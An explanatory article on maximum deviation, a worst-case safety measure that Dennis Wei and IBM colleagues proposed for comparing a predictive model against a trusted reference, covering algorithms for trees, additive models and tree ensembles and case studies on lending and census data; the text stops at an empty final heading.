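# Dennis Wei and colleagues on maximum deviation as a safety test for interpretable models

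## What maximum deviation measures and why it was proposed

Maximum deviation is a measure for checking the safety of a predictive model, a program that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. To compute it, an analyst picks a second model whose behaviour experts already trust, then searches a large set of possible inputs for the one on which the two models' outputs differ most. The size of that difference is the maximum deviation. Dennis Wei, Rahul Nair, Amit Dhurandhar, Kush Varshney, Elizabeth Daly and Moninder Singh, all researchers at IBM, introduced the measure at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) proposed it to answer what safety means for a predictive model. They also argued that a readable structure helps because it makes the largest difference easier to find.

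Wei is a research staff member in IBM's Trustworthy AI department and has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He works on interpretability, algorithmic fairness and causal inference. In 2018 he co-won the FICO Explainable Machine Learning Challenge.

### The models in question

A predictive model is a mathematical function. Its inputs, called features, might be a mortgage applicant's income and debts and the value of the house, and its output might be the probability that the lender approves the loan. A training algorithm fits the function to past cases with known outcomes.

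A model that gives a yes-or-no answer usually computes a score, then compares it with a threshold. The score may be a probability p between 0 and 1, or the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them convenient for models that add up contributions from many features.

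The argument involves three types of model. A decision tree puts each input through a branching series of tests, such as whether the debt-to-income ratio is above 52%, until it reaches a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same output. An additive model computes one function per feature, sums the results and converts the sum to an output. Logistic regression is a special case in which each function of a numerical feature is a straight line. Explainable Boosting Machines, which Wei and colleagues use in their experiments, also allow curves and steps. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of many decision trees.

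Researchers call small decision trees and additive models interpretable because a person can read them. A small tree fits on a page. In an additive model, each feature's contribution is independent of the other features, so a person can plot the functions one at a time. Researchers do not usually call tree ensembles interpretable, because nobody can follow a hundred trees at once, even if each one may be readable.

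The alternative is to keep a "black box", a model that nobody can read, and afterwards fit a simpler account of it, called a post hoc explanation. This might be a small decision tree trained to imitate a large neural network, and it may differ from what the network does.

### The older argument that readable models are safer

Varshney had worked on the link between safety and interpretability for some years. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) used a definition from engineering, in which making a system safer means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected harm, which can be calculated if the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means the probabilities are unknown for lack of information that someone could in principle gather.

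Ordinary training minimises average error on past cases, so it addresses risk but not uncertainty. Future cases may come from a different population. Even if they come from the same one, the training data may contain almost no examples from large regions of the input space. In those regions, the output depends almost entirely on the assumptions built into the type of model.

Engineers call a design inherently safe when it removes a hazard instead of controlling it. The standard example is an airship filled with helium instead of hydrogen. Varshney and Alemzadeh put interpretable models in the same category, because a person who reads the model can find a rule that reflects a quirk of the data and remove it before it does harm. They did not extend this to post hoc explanations. A post hoc explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions, so inspecting and repairing it gives no assurance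 that the hazard is gone from the model.

Rudin (2018) went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that an explanation that matched the black box on every input would be equal to it and could replace it. Any explanation that leaves the original model necessary must therefore be wrong on some inputs. In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, so it is wrong in 10% of cases. A user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

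Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so an explanation such as "predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, when it fitted a linear model containing race and drew conclusions about COMPAS itself.

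Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that using only interpretable models might reduce accuracy somewhat on standard tests. But Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for most tabular data with meaningful features, and points to a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

Neither work measures how much safer a readable model is. The 90% agreement rate would be the same whether the other 10% were all borderline cases where the two outputs hardly differ or included a small group of people for whom the black box is wildly wrong. The argument from inspection is also incomplete, because it relies on a human reader noticing the bad rule. Wei and colleagues wanted to quantify the worst case and automate some of the inspection. In a May 2022 talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*,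 Varshney (2022) presented the then unpublished result as "Certifying safety", alongside the earlier engineering framework.

### The formula and its parts

The definition is one line:

maximum deviation = max over all x in C of D(f(x), f0(x))

Here f is the model being assessed and f0 is the reference model. C is the certification set (the inputs to search), and D is the deviation function, which measures how far apart two outputs are.

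Suppose a hospital is considering a new model f that estimates, from body temperature alone, the probability that a patient will need intensive care. The model gives 0.05 below 38°C and 0.4 at 38°C or above. The doctors' existing rule f0 gives 0.05 between 35°C and 38°C, 0.5 at 38°C or above, and 0.9 below 35°C, because hypothermia is dangerous. Of the hospital's last thousand patients, 799 had a normal temperature, 200 had a fever and one was below 35°C. The models differ by only about 0.02 on average over those patients, but their maximum deviation is 0.85, which occurs at every temperature below 35°C.

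Wei and colleagues assume full access to the assessed model f, including its structure and all its parameters. Much of their later mathematics depends on this assumption.

**The reference model.** The reference f0 stands for expected behaviour, and the method takes its safety as given. In the simplest case it is a constant, such as the average prediction. More usefully, it varies with the input, and Wei and colleagues suggest three places to find one:

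- An existing model from the field, which need not involve machine learning at all. Credit scores are one example; the CHADS2 score for stroke risk is another. Thousands of practitioners have used such scores for decades and know how they behave.
- An interpretable model that experts have checked. Process engineers in semiconductor manufacturing like decision trees, and they would accept one trained on data only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures in it made sense for the process.
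- A model with a long record of testing or a regulator's approval. In the United States, the maker of an approved medical device that uses machine learning may change the model if it can show "substantial equivalence" to the approved version. The approved version is then f0, and a small maximum deviation is evidence of equivalence.

A reference model can count as "safe" for different reasons. Doctors have used stroke scores for decades, whereas a retailer's old recommendation model may only have run for a long time without obvious trouble. Some tasks have no general reference. Nobody can write down a complete rule for driving a car, for example, though "stop or turn if there is an obstacle ahead" would be enough to check one kind of situation. The result always depends on the choice of reference, and a poor one can hide a problem.

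The certification set C should contain every input that the model might conceivably receive, including very improbable ones, such as Wei and colleagues' example of a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. It may also extend beyond the population in the training data. For example, one could train a model on men and then search for its worst behaviour on women. Rare inputs count in full because of epistemic uncertainty. Harmful outputs often arise exactly where the data showed no sign of a problem, and weighting inputs by their frequency would obscure those regions. In the hospital example, deleting the single hypothermic patient as an outlier and searching only the remaining temperatures would cut the maximum deviation from 0.85 to 0.1. Ideally, C excludes physically or logically impossible inputs, although the simple shapes that make the search easy may let some in.

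For a table with a modest number of features, C can be the whole input space. This works badly for images and other data with very many features, because most combinations of values don't resemble real data. C can then be a union of balls, which contains every point within a distance r of at least one example in some dataset. Wei and colleagues use balls in which each feature can vary independently by up to r, with numerical features measured in standard deviations. When r = 0, C contains only the examples, and as r grows without limit, C becomes the whole input space. The examples need no labels, since the search compares two models with each other and doesn't use the true outcome. An analyst can also run the search separately on parts of C, such as each age group.

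The deviation function D compares the models' scores, not their final yes-or-no labels. Labels can exaggerate or hide a difference between models. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite labels although the models nearly agree. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label although one model is close to undecided and the other is almost certain. The absolute difference of the probabilities is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.48 for the second, which reflects how far apart the models are better than the labels do.

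Any D should be zero when the outputs are equal and never decrease as they move further apart. Often D should also be symmetric, so that it treats both models the same way. If a model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person, D can assign the refusal an intermediate penalty, lower than for the worst possible answer.

The scale of the scores still matters. A change from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 is larger than a change from 0.98 to 0.999 when measured in probability (0.2 against 0.019), but smaller when measured in log-odds (about 0.8 against 3.0). Two analysts with the same models and the same certification set could therefore find different worst inputs. A lender who cares about approval rates would probably want probabilities, while someone who cares whether an event has a chance of one in fifty or one in a thousand might prefer log-odds.

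### How it differs from robustness checks and robust training

Researchers already had worst-case tests for machine learning. In the best known, robustness certification, they try to prove that a model's classification of one input stays the same for every input within a small distance. For neural networks, that distance is typically at most 0.1 in rescaled feature values. Computing maximum deviation involves two models and a search over the whole certification set instead of a small neighbourhood.

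A model that returned the same answer for every patient would pass any robustness check, because no change to the input could alter its output, but its answer could still be far from the doctors' rule for everyone with hypothermia. Robustness certification is in effect a special case of the formula with a constant reference. Wei and colleagues expected certification techniques to be useful for comparing two neural networks, but left that problem to later work.

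Robust training is less closely related to maximum deviation. It is meant to produce a model with the smallest possible worst-case loss, whereas maximum deviation compares two finished models without changing either.

### Reading the result

A large maximum deviation is a reason to investigate, but two models may differ for good reasons, for example because the new one has learned a real pattern that the old one lacks. Wei and colleagues think it would be "overly simplistic" to treat maximum deviation as one more metric to minimise when choosing a model. A developer who did so would push every new model back towards the old one, including its mistakes.

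A small maximum deviation is in some ways the stronger result. If the maximum over C is 0.03, the new model's output is within 0.03 of the reference everywhere in C, including in rare cases. It can therefore support a claim that the model is equivalent to an approved device. But this guarantee is only as good as the reference, because a model that exactly copied a bad rule would have a maximum deviation of zero.

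Wei and colleagues care as much about the input that produces the maximum deviation as about the maximum itself. The hospital can learn from a deviation of 0.85 only that the models conflict somewhere. If it also knows that the conflict occurs below 35°C, a doctor can see that the new model has no branch for hypothermia. If instead the old rule had lacked that branch and the new model had learned it, the search would have returned the same 0.85 at the same temperatures, and the right response would have been to correct the old rule.

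## Computing the maximum for trees, additive models and tree ensembles

The hospital's two rules depend only on temperature, so a person can find the worst input by eye. A mortgage model may have dozens of features, some of them continuous, so its certification set contains infinitely many inputs, and testing even a large sample can miss the worst one. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained an ensemble of 100 trees to predict where an earthquake would make the ground slide towards a river bank or other open edge. Kumar then checked whether the model ever predicted sliding more than 2.5 km from such an edge under weak shaking. Testing a grid of 1.6 billion inputs found no such case, but a solver that analyses the model's structure found one in 0.19 seconds, in a band of distances about five metres wide.

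Wei and colleagues compute the maximum deviation using the structure of the models instead of sampling inputs. The computation required depends on the type of model.

### Two decision trees

A leaf of a decision tree is a box. For each feature it allows an interval or a set of categories, and every combination of allowed values belongs to the leaf. (This holds when each test concerns one feature. Wei and colleagues leave out "oblique" trees, whose tests combine several features.)

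Where a leaf of the assessed model f overlaps a leaf of the reference f0, both outputs are constant, so one calculation gives the deviation for the whole overlap. The maximum deviation is the largest value of D among the pairs of leaves that overlap inside the certification set C. If f has L leaves and f0 has L0, there are at most L × L0 pairs to check (Proposition 1), so a 50-leaf tree and an 8-leaf reference require at most 400 calculations of D.

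Suppose a lender's reference tree gives a probability of approval of 0.2 if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds 52%, and 0.8 otherwise. The new tree looks only at the loan as a share of the property's value. It gives 0.4 if this loan-to-value ratio exceeds 80%, and 0.9 otherwise. Every leaf of one tree overlaps every leaf of the other:

| Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | Reference f0 | Assessed f | Deviation |
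| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 52% | above 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| above 52% | 80% or less | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 52% or less | above 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 52% or less | 80% or less | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The maximum deviation is 0.7, for applicants with heavy debts and a relatively small loan. If C contains only loan-to-value ratios above 80%, the second and fourth rows are excluded and the maximum falls to 0.4. The search returns a region of inputs, which a loan officer can read as a description of a type of applicant.

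Checking for overlap takes little computation, because two boxes overlap exactly when their allowed values overlap on every feature. If C is a union of balls of the kind Wei and colleagues use, each ball is also a box, and a pair of leaves counts if its overlap meets at least one ball. The method also covers rule lists ("if debt is above 52%, refuse; otherwise, if ..."), provided that each rule tests a single feature, because such a list is a tree with all its branches on one side.

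### An additive model against a tree

When f is an additive model and the reference is a tree, the reference's output is a constant y0 within each of its leaves. D never shrinks as f moves further from y0, so the largest deviation in a leaf occurs where f is highest or lowest. Since f is an increasing function of the sum of the features' contributions, it is enough to find the largest and smallest possible sums in the leaf, convert both to outputs and keep the one further from y0 as measured by D (Proposition 2). Repeating this for all L0 leaves of the reference takes 2 × L0 optimisations.

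Each optimisation splits up by feature. If C is a product of per-feature sets, meaning that the value of one feature never restricts the values allowed for another, then

max over x of [f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd)] = max f1(x1) + ... + max fd(xd)

and the same holds for the minimum. With 20 features that can each take ten values, there are 10^20 possible inputs, but an analyst needs to look up only 200 contributions. The cost grows linearly with the number of features. For a straight line, the two ends of the interval are enough; for a step function, the analyst checks each step once.

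Suppose the lender replaces the new tree with an additive model that works in log-odds. Its debt function is −0.5 just above a ratio of 52% and falls to −2 at the highest ratios. Its loan-to-value function adds 1.5 at 80% or less and nothing above that. In the reference's high-debt leaf, the sum therefore ranges from −2 + 0 = −2 to −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and the probability from 0.119 to 0.731. The reference gives 0.2 there, so the two candidates for the largest deviation are 0.081 and 0.531.

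In the low-debt leaf, say the debt function lies between −0.5 and 1. The sum then ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and the probability from 0.378 to 0.924. Here f differs from the reference's 0.8 by at most 0.422, so the overall maximum deviation is the 0.531 found in another leaf. Because the features contribute separately, the calculation also shows how much each one adds to the sum.

The product assumption matters because, if C excluded applicants with both a high debt ratio and a low loan-to-value ratio, maximising each function separately would produce such an applicant. An analyst can instead search the smallest box that contains C, which gives an upper bound on the true maximum. If C is a union of balls, the analyst can also treat each ball separately and take the largest result, though the computation grows with the number of balls. For logistic regression, C need only be convex, because maximising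 a linear function over a convex set is a standard problem.

If D is symmetric, the same method with the roles reversed can also compare a tree with an additive reference. Comparing two additive models further requires that D depend only on the difference between the two sums, which for logistic regression means measuring the deviation in log-odds. The difference f − f0 is then additive too, so one maximisation and one minimisation over C are enough.

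The trick doesn't work for probabilities, because the input where two models differ most in log-odds need not be the one where they differ most in probability. Wei and colleagues leave other tractable cases to future work. A limit on the difference in log-odds still implies a limit on the difference in probability. If two models never differ by more than 1 in log-odds, their probabilities never differ by more than about 0.245.

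All of this requires the model to be strictly additive, which is a stronger condition than being readable. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) can include pairwise terms, which are functions of two features that can still be plotted as heat maps. Wei and colleagues switched these terms off in their experiments. Kumar kept them, and the hardest query on an EBM with only four features took 1,331 seconds and required a solver specialised for linear arithmetic. The same query, about distance and weak shaking, took 0.19 seconds on the 100-tree ensemble, which few people would call readable. This result counts against any simple claim that readable models are easier to check, although a method designed for pairwise terms might still close much of the gap.

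### Tree ensembles: cliques of overlapping leaves

With an ensemble of K trees, an input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the ensemble adds or averages the values of those leaves. Checking every combination of leaves, as with two trees, is impractical for a large ensemble, because 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Most of these are impossible because their leaves have conflicting conditions, such as a debt ratio above 52% in one tree and below 40% in another. The difficulty is finding the possible combinations without listing the rest.

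In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a graph problem. They draw a node for every leaf of every tree and connect two nodes when their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the nodes form K groups, one per tree, with no connections inside a group. Wei and colleagues add the leaves of the reference tree as one more group. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other, and the relevant cliques contain one leaf from each of the K + 1 trees.

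The search requires an input that lies in every leaf of a clique. Such an input exists because the leaves are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common region. This isn't true of most shapes, and three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. Chen and colleagues prove it for boxes one feature at a time. Suppose three leaves allow debt ratios of 30–50%, 40–60% and 45–70%. The interval that starts last begins at 45%. Each of the others overlaps it, so each must end above 45%, and values just above 45% belong to all three. The same argument works for any number of intervals and for every feature, so the leaves share a whole box of inputs. Every clique with one leaf per tree therefore corresponds to a region of inputs where the ensemble and the reference are both constant, and finding the maximum deviation means finding the clique with the largest D.

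The number of cliques can still be enormous. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the work grows at most as the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. For two trees the first bound is n², and Wei and colleagues describe Proposition 1 as a slight refinement of that case. Because of the second bound, models with few features are manageable however many trees they have. When both K and d are large, neither bound helps much. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble.

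Wei and colleagues therefore use a search that bounds the maximum as it runs. It builds a clique one leaf at a time, usually starting with the reference because that is the smallest tree. A completed clique is a real region with a known deviation, so the true maximum is at least that large. For an incomplete clique, the search takes from each remaining tree the most extreme leaf compatible with the leaves already chosen. It does not check whether these extreme leaves are compatible with each other, so the resulting deviation may be unattainable, but no completion of the clique can exceed it. If this upper bound is no larger than a deviation already found, the search skips every completion of that clique.

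Suppose the lender's new model is the average of two trees. Tree A is the earlier tree, which gives 0.4 if loan-to-value exceeds 80% and 0.9 otherwise. Tree B gives 0.8 if loan-to-value exceeds 90% and 0.5 otherwise. The reference is unchanged.

1. The search starts with the reference's high-debt leaf, where the output is 0.2. The highest values in A and B are 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85, so the deviation here is at most 0.65. No applicant reaches this, since the two values require incompatible loan-to-value ratios.
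2. It adds A's leaf with the value 0.9. The only leaf of B that overlaps it has the value 0.5. The clique is complete, the average is 0.7 and the deviation is 0.5.
3. It goes back and tries A's other leaf, 0.4. Both of B's leaves overlap this one, and the higher is 0.8, so the average is at most 0.6 and the deviation at most 0.4. That is less than 0.5, so the search stops here.
4. In the reference's low-debt leaf, where the output is 0.8, the ensemble's average must lie between 0.45 and 0.85. The deviation is at most 0.35, and the search skips the whole leaf.

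The maximum is exactly 0.5, and the search has completed only one of the six possible cliques. With hundreds of trees, the search may not finish. An analyst can then stop it and report an interval, from the best deviation found to the highest upper bound among the branches still open. An upper bound of 0.3 would show that the models never differ by more than 0.3, even if the exact maximum were unknown.

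The published pseudocode does not quite match this description. It keeps one running maximum of the upper bounds computed so far. If time runs out, that maximum leaves out branches the search has not reached, so the true maximum could be higher. Keeping a list of all open branches would fix this. The code was proprietary when the paper appeared, so readers could not check which version produced the published bounds.

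When C is a union of balls, the search must also confirm that a single ball overlaps all the leaves in a clique. Otherwise, each leaf could overlap C in a different ball, and the region the leaves share could lie outside C.

### Where the bounds came from and how tight they are

Chen and colleagues compute bounds differently, by merging the trees in small groups, replacing each set of overlapping leaves with a single box, and repeating with the merged groups. At any stage, adding up the highest value in each group gives an upper bound on the ensemble's output, and the bound becomes exact once all the trees are in one group. They tested this on robustness, meaning how far an input must move before its label changes. On a 300-tree model of particle-physics data, an exact method took 68 minutes per input. Their method took 1.3 seconds and guaranteed a safe distance 79% as large as the true one.

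Wei and colleagues took their upper bound from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), which introduced a tool called VERITAS. It keeps a list of incomplete cliques and always extends the most promising one first, so its upper bound is valid whenever it stops. It can also reject combinations that break a stated rule, such as two categories of the same feature both being true. This could keep some logically impossible inputs out of C.

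VERITAS already covered much of what maximum deviation requires. Devos and colleagues state their general problem as finding two inputs, subject to constraints, that maximise the difference between two models' outputs. If the two inputs are constrained to be identical, the maximum difference is the maximum deviation in one direction, and swapping the models gives the other. Wei and colleagues mainly added the use of a trusted reference as a safety standard and the results for additive models.

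The formulation by Devos and colleagues also allows the reference to be an ensemble. Subtracting an ensemble is the same as adding its trees with the sign of every leaf value reversed, so the difference between two ensembles is a larger ensemble. Wei and colleagues give the algorithm only for a single-tree reference, although one of their examples is a retailer's old recommendation model, which might well be an ensemble. The extension to ensemble references works if D compares the summed scores.

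The tests of VERITAS are a better guide than the robustness results to how well such a search handles maximum deviation. A robustness check immediately rules out most leaves because they lie too far from the input. Devos and colleagues point out that the hardest task is to find the highest output over the whole input space, and searching a large certification set is close to that task. They generated 2,160 problems of varying difficulty for each of four datasets, with 25 to 500 trees per ensemble and 30 seconds per problem. VERITAS found the exact answer three to five times as often as the method of Chen and colleagues. On three of the datasets, the gap between its bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. This is an improvement, but an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 would still be of little use to a regulator. The gaps also widened as the trees became deeper and more numerous.

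### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have made exact answers practical for larger ensembles, often while working on feature sensitivity. An ensemble is sensitive to a feature such as age if changing only that feature can clearly change the output. Computing maximum deviation also requires a search over the whole input space, but it compares the outputs of two models at the same input.

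Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that the problem is NP-hard but built a tool that still handles fairly large ensembles. Namrita Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extended the approach to ensembles of up to 800 trees. They also steer the search towards examples close to real data, which addresses the common complaint that worst-case methods find inputs too strange to matter. For maximum deviation, this would have a drawback as well as a benefit, because a wide certification set is meant to include strange inputs.

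A single worst input doesn't show how common the problem is. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the regions of the input space where an ensemble is sensitive, to within a guaranteed margin of error. They tested the method on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees. A similar count for two models could show whether they conflict only in a small part of the input space or throughout it. It would not give the share of people affected, because a region may contain thousands of applicants or none.

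*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, a 2025 comparison of training methods, reports that verification takes from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds depending on the dataset, and that the time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted ensembles, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. These times are for robustness checks, and a search over a large certification set could take longer.

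Another option is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature lie far apart. This allows robustness to be verified in polynomial time, with a limited loss of accuracy. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues extended the idea to boosted ensembles in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*. Such models can be quick to check even when they have too many trees for anyone to read. However, the speed-up requires that the input move only a short distance relative to the spacing of the thresholds. A certification set that covers the whole input space has no such limit, so the speed-up probably does not carry over to maximum deviation.

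## What the lending and income case studies showed

Wei and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets: US mortgage applications, census records labelled by income, and loans made through the online platform Lending Club. They wanted to see whether the worst inputs reveal anything useful about the models. They also measured how the maximum deviation changes as the assessed model becomes more complex and the certification set grows.

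### Data, models and references

The mortgage data come from records that US lenders filed for 2018 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Wei and colleagues kept completed applications for ordinary loans to buy a single-family main home. They removed demographic columns, because lenders may not base decisions on them, and columns that lenders fill in only after deciding. They then took a 10% sample and used 80% of it for training and 20% for testing.

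Lenders had approved nearly 93% of these applications, so a model could reach that accuracy by approving everyone. To correct for this, Wei and colleagues gave the two outcomes equal weight in training. They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on approved applications and its accuracy on refused ones, so a model that approves everyone scores 50%.

The Adult Income models use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The Lending Club models use data on 2.26 million loans to predict whether the borrower will repay. Wei and colleagues left out the total paid so far, which becomes known at about the same time as the outcome and would have pushed accuracy into the high 90s.

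For each dataset, Wei and colleagues used a decision tree with eight leaves as the reference and compared it with other trees, logistic regressions, EBMs without pairwise terms, and random forests. The table gives test accuracy (balanced accuracy for mortgages), using the best result for each type of assessed model.

| Dataset | Reference tree | Logistic regression | EBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
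| Mortgages | 70.9% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| Adult Income | 85.0% | 85.3% | 87.2% |
| Lending Club | 79.8% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

The deviation function was the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities, so its maximum possible value was 1. The certification set was a union of balls of radius r around the test cases. Searches on trees and forests stopped after two hours and returned the best bounds found by then. Readers could not rerun the experiments because the code was proprietary.

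### Three disagreements between the models

On Adult Income, the reference tree gives married, well-educated people with high capital gains a 0.996 probability of earning more than $50,000. Wei and colleagues searched this group for the person to whom an EBM gave the lowest probability. Capital loss contributed most to the gap between the two models, and as r grew, its value settled between $1,598 and $1,759, where the EBM's function for capital loss has an odd dip. People who report capital losses usually do so to offset gains and tend to have high incomes, so the researchers suspect the dip is an artefact, although they did not trace its cause.

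Someone who plotted the EBM's functions one by one could also have spotted the dip, but the search picks out the feature that contributes most to the largest disagreement. The search needed a fairly large certification set to find the dip, which appeared only at r = 0.8. Up to r = 0.6, the worst inputs had capital losses close to zero.

On the mortgage data, an EBM gave some applicants a much higher probability of approval than the reference model did. All of them had debt-to-income ratios above 52%, for which the reference predicts a low probability, and all had requested preapproval, which greatly raises the EBM's prediction. At r = 0, the worst case was a real applicant with a ratio of 55% and a loan worth 74% of the property's value. As r grew, the worst cases also had other favourable features, such as a loan below a third of the property's value. An expert might decide that the reference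 is right to predict a low probability for people with such heavy debts, whether or not they requested preapproval.

The largest gap in the other direction occurred in a leaf that the reference tree reaches after separating out several clearer cases. The tree gives everyone in this leaf a probability of 0.652. The worst test case was a Californian with an income of $77,000 who wanted to borrow 95% of the price of a $415,000 home. At r = 0.4, the worst input was an applicant with an income of at most $28,500, a $120,000 property, a loan for at least the property's full value and a debt-to-income ratio of 52%. The EBM gives such a person a much lower probability, which seems sensible. An expert might conclude that the reference tree is too crude and should be improved.

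These expert judgements are hypothetical. Wei and colleagues write only that an expert "might" reach them, and no lender or underwriter took part. They also assume that experts had approved the mortgage tree, which an algorithm had fitted to the data. The examples do show that the search can turn a difference between two models into a specific question about a recognisable kind of applicant. It remains unknown whether experts would agree on the answers, or find problems this way that they would otherwise miss.

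### How the maximum varied

On Adult Income, trees with 9 and 10 leaves had a maximum deviation of only 0.114 from the 8-leaf reference, and the deviation stayed moderate up to 26 leaves. The small deviation at 9 leaves offers limited reassurance, because a 9-leaf tree trained on the same data is probably the reference with one leaf split in two. Scikit-learn, the software used, grows a tree with a limited number of leaves by repeatedly splitting whichever leaf brings the largest improvement. On the mortgage data, the deviation was also small at 10 leaves but rose rapidly as the number of leaves increased.

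For logistic regression, the maximum deviation grew with the total size of the coefficients. For EBMs, it barely changed when Wei and colleagues allowed finer steps in each function, probably because finer steps add detail without making the highest and lowest values more extreme. The difference was clearest on Lending Club, where logistic regression deviated much more than the EBM. Over the whole input space, logistic regression deviated most for a borrower with an income of $100 a year and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%. A straight line keeps rising or falling out to such extreme values, whereas the EBM's functions level off.

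Logistic regression is at least as easy to read as an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Their readable structure made the maximum deviation easy to compute for both models but did not keep it small for both.

For logistic regression and EBMs, the maximum deviation was larger with r above 0 than on the test cases alone, so ordinary testing would have understated the worst case. It also jumped at r = 1, because the encoding turns each category into a separate 0-or-1 feature and a smaller ball cannot contain a change of category. On the mortgage data, the EBM's maximum at r = 1 already equalled its maximum over the whole input space. For single trees, the maximum did not change with r, so some test case already lay in the worst pair of leaves. Testing on real cases would have found the maximum for these trees, but nobody could have known that without the search.

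On Adult Income, accuracy and maximum deviation tended to rise together at first, but then accuracy stalled while deviation kept rising. In logistic regression, for example, a weaker penalty on large coefficients let their total size grow from 17.3 to 79.1, while accuracy slipped from 85.3% to 85.2%. Wei and colleagues read this as growing risk with no benefit. That comes close to using maximum deviation to choose between models, which they warn against, but it is easier to defend when the extra complexity doesn't improve accuracy.

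Wei and colleagues also measured robust accuracy, the share of cases that a model still classifies correctly after the worst possible change of up to 0.1 in each feature. Among EBMs, robust accuracy fell as the steps became finer, even though maximum deviation barely changed. So a model can become more sensitive to small changes in its inputs without deviating much further from its reference model.

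### Whether larger forests deviate less

For random forests on Adult Income, the upper bound on the maximum deviation fell as the number of trees grew into the hundreds. On Lending Club, the bound stayed around 0.7. Wei and colleagues conclude that the maximum deviation does not increase with the number of trees.

The bounds alone do not prove that the maximum deviation is smaller for larger forests. Suppose the search places the maximum between 0.70 and 0.95 for a small forest and between 0.65 and 0.85 for a large one. The upper bound is lower for the large forest, but the true values could be 0.71 for the small forest and 0.84 for the large one. A proof would require the large forest's upper bound to be lower than a deviation the search had found in the small forest. Wei and colleagues plot both bounds but do not make this argument, and they report that deviations became harder to find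 as the forests grew. If their code followed the published pseudocode, some upper bounds from unfinished searches may also be too low.

A better reason to believe the conclusion is that a random forest averages its trees, so a 200-tree forest is the average of two 100-tree forests. If those two have maximum deviations of 0.8 and 0.7, the combined forest can deviate by at most 0.75 on any input, because its deviation never exceeds the average of theirs. So adding trees of the same kind cannot raise the maximum deviation on average, although it can in a particular forest. This argument does not apply to boosted ensembles, which sum their trees instead of averaging them.

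### Objections to the method

On Adult Income, the logistic regression deviated most from the reference for an imaginary 17-year-old with the lowest level of education who works one hour a week and has large capital gains. The reference predicts a high income because of the gains, while the regression predicts a low one because of the other features. One could object that taking the worst case over such a wide set of inputs exaggerates the danger, and Wei and colleagues accept that their values may be higher than necessary. But they chose the worst case deliberately, and giving more weight to likely inputs would weaken the guarantee. They also suggest that when two sensible models conflict this sharply, perhaps a person should decide instead.

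Some inputs in the certification set are impossible, not just unlikely. In the Adult Income results, the worst inputs included a female "husband". Wei and colleagues found no impossible combinations among the six features that contributed most to the deviation, and the features in the impossible combinations contributed much less. They leave excluding such inputs to future work.

Some constraints on the inputs are easier to enforce than others. An analyst can exclude female husbands and male wives by searching men and women separately and removing one category from each search, which keeps the calculation for additive models simple. The Lending Club data is harder to constrain because formulas link income, debt ratios, interest rates and instalments. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether their worst-case borrowers violate these formulas. The fast calculation assumes that each feature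 can vary independently, and enforcing the formulas would break that assumption.

A developer could also choose a reference that hides the new model's faults. Wei and colleagues raise this possibility, recommend transparent documentation of where the reference came from, and see value in using more than one. Documentation lets outsiders object to a bad reference, but only if someone recognises that it is bad.

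Wei and colleagues' experiments show that a reference model chosen in good faith can still be weak. On Lending Club, the reference, a decision tree, was no more accurate than a model that predicts repayment for everyone, although it was better at ranking borrowers by risk. A large deviation from such a tree is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Each reference was also trained on the same data as the models compared with it, so an error in the data could affect both without causing them to deviate.

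### Describing differences on sampled data

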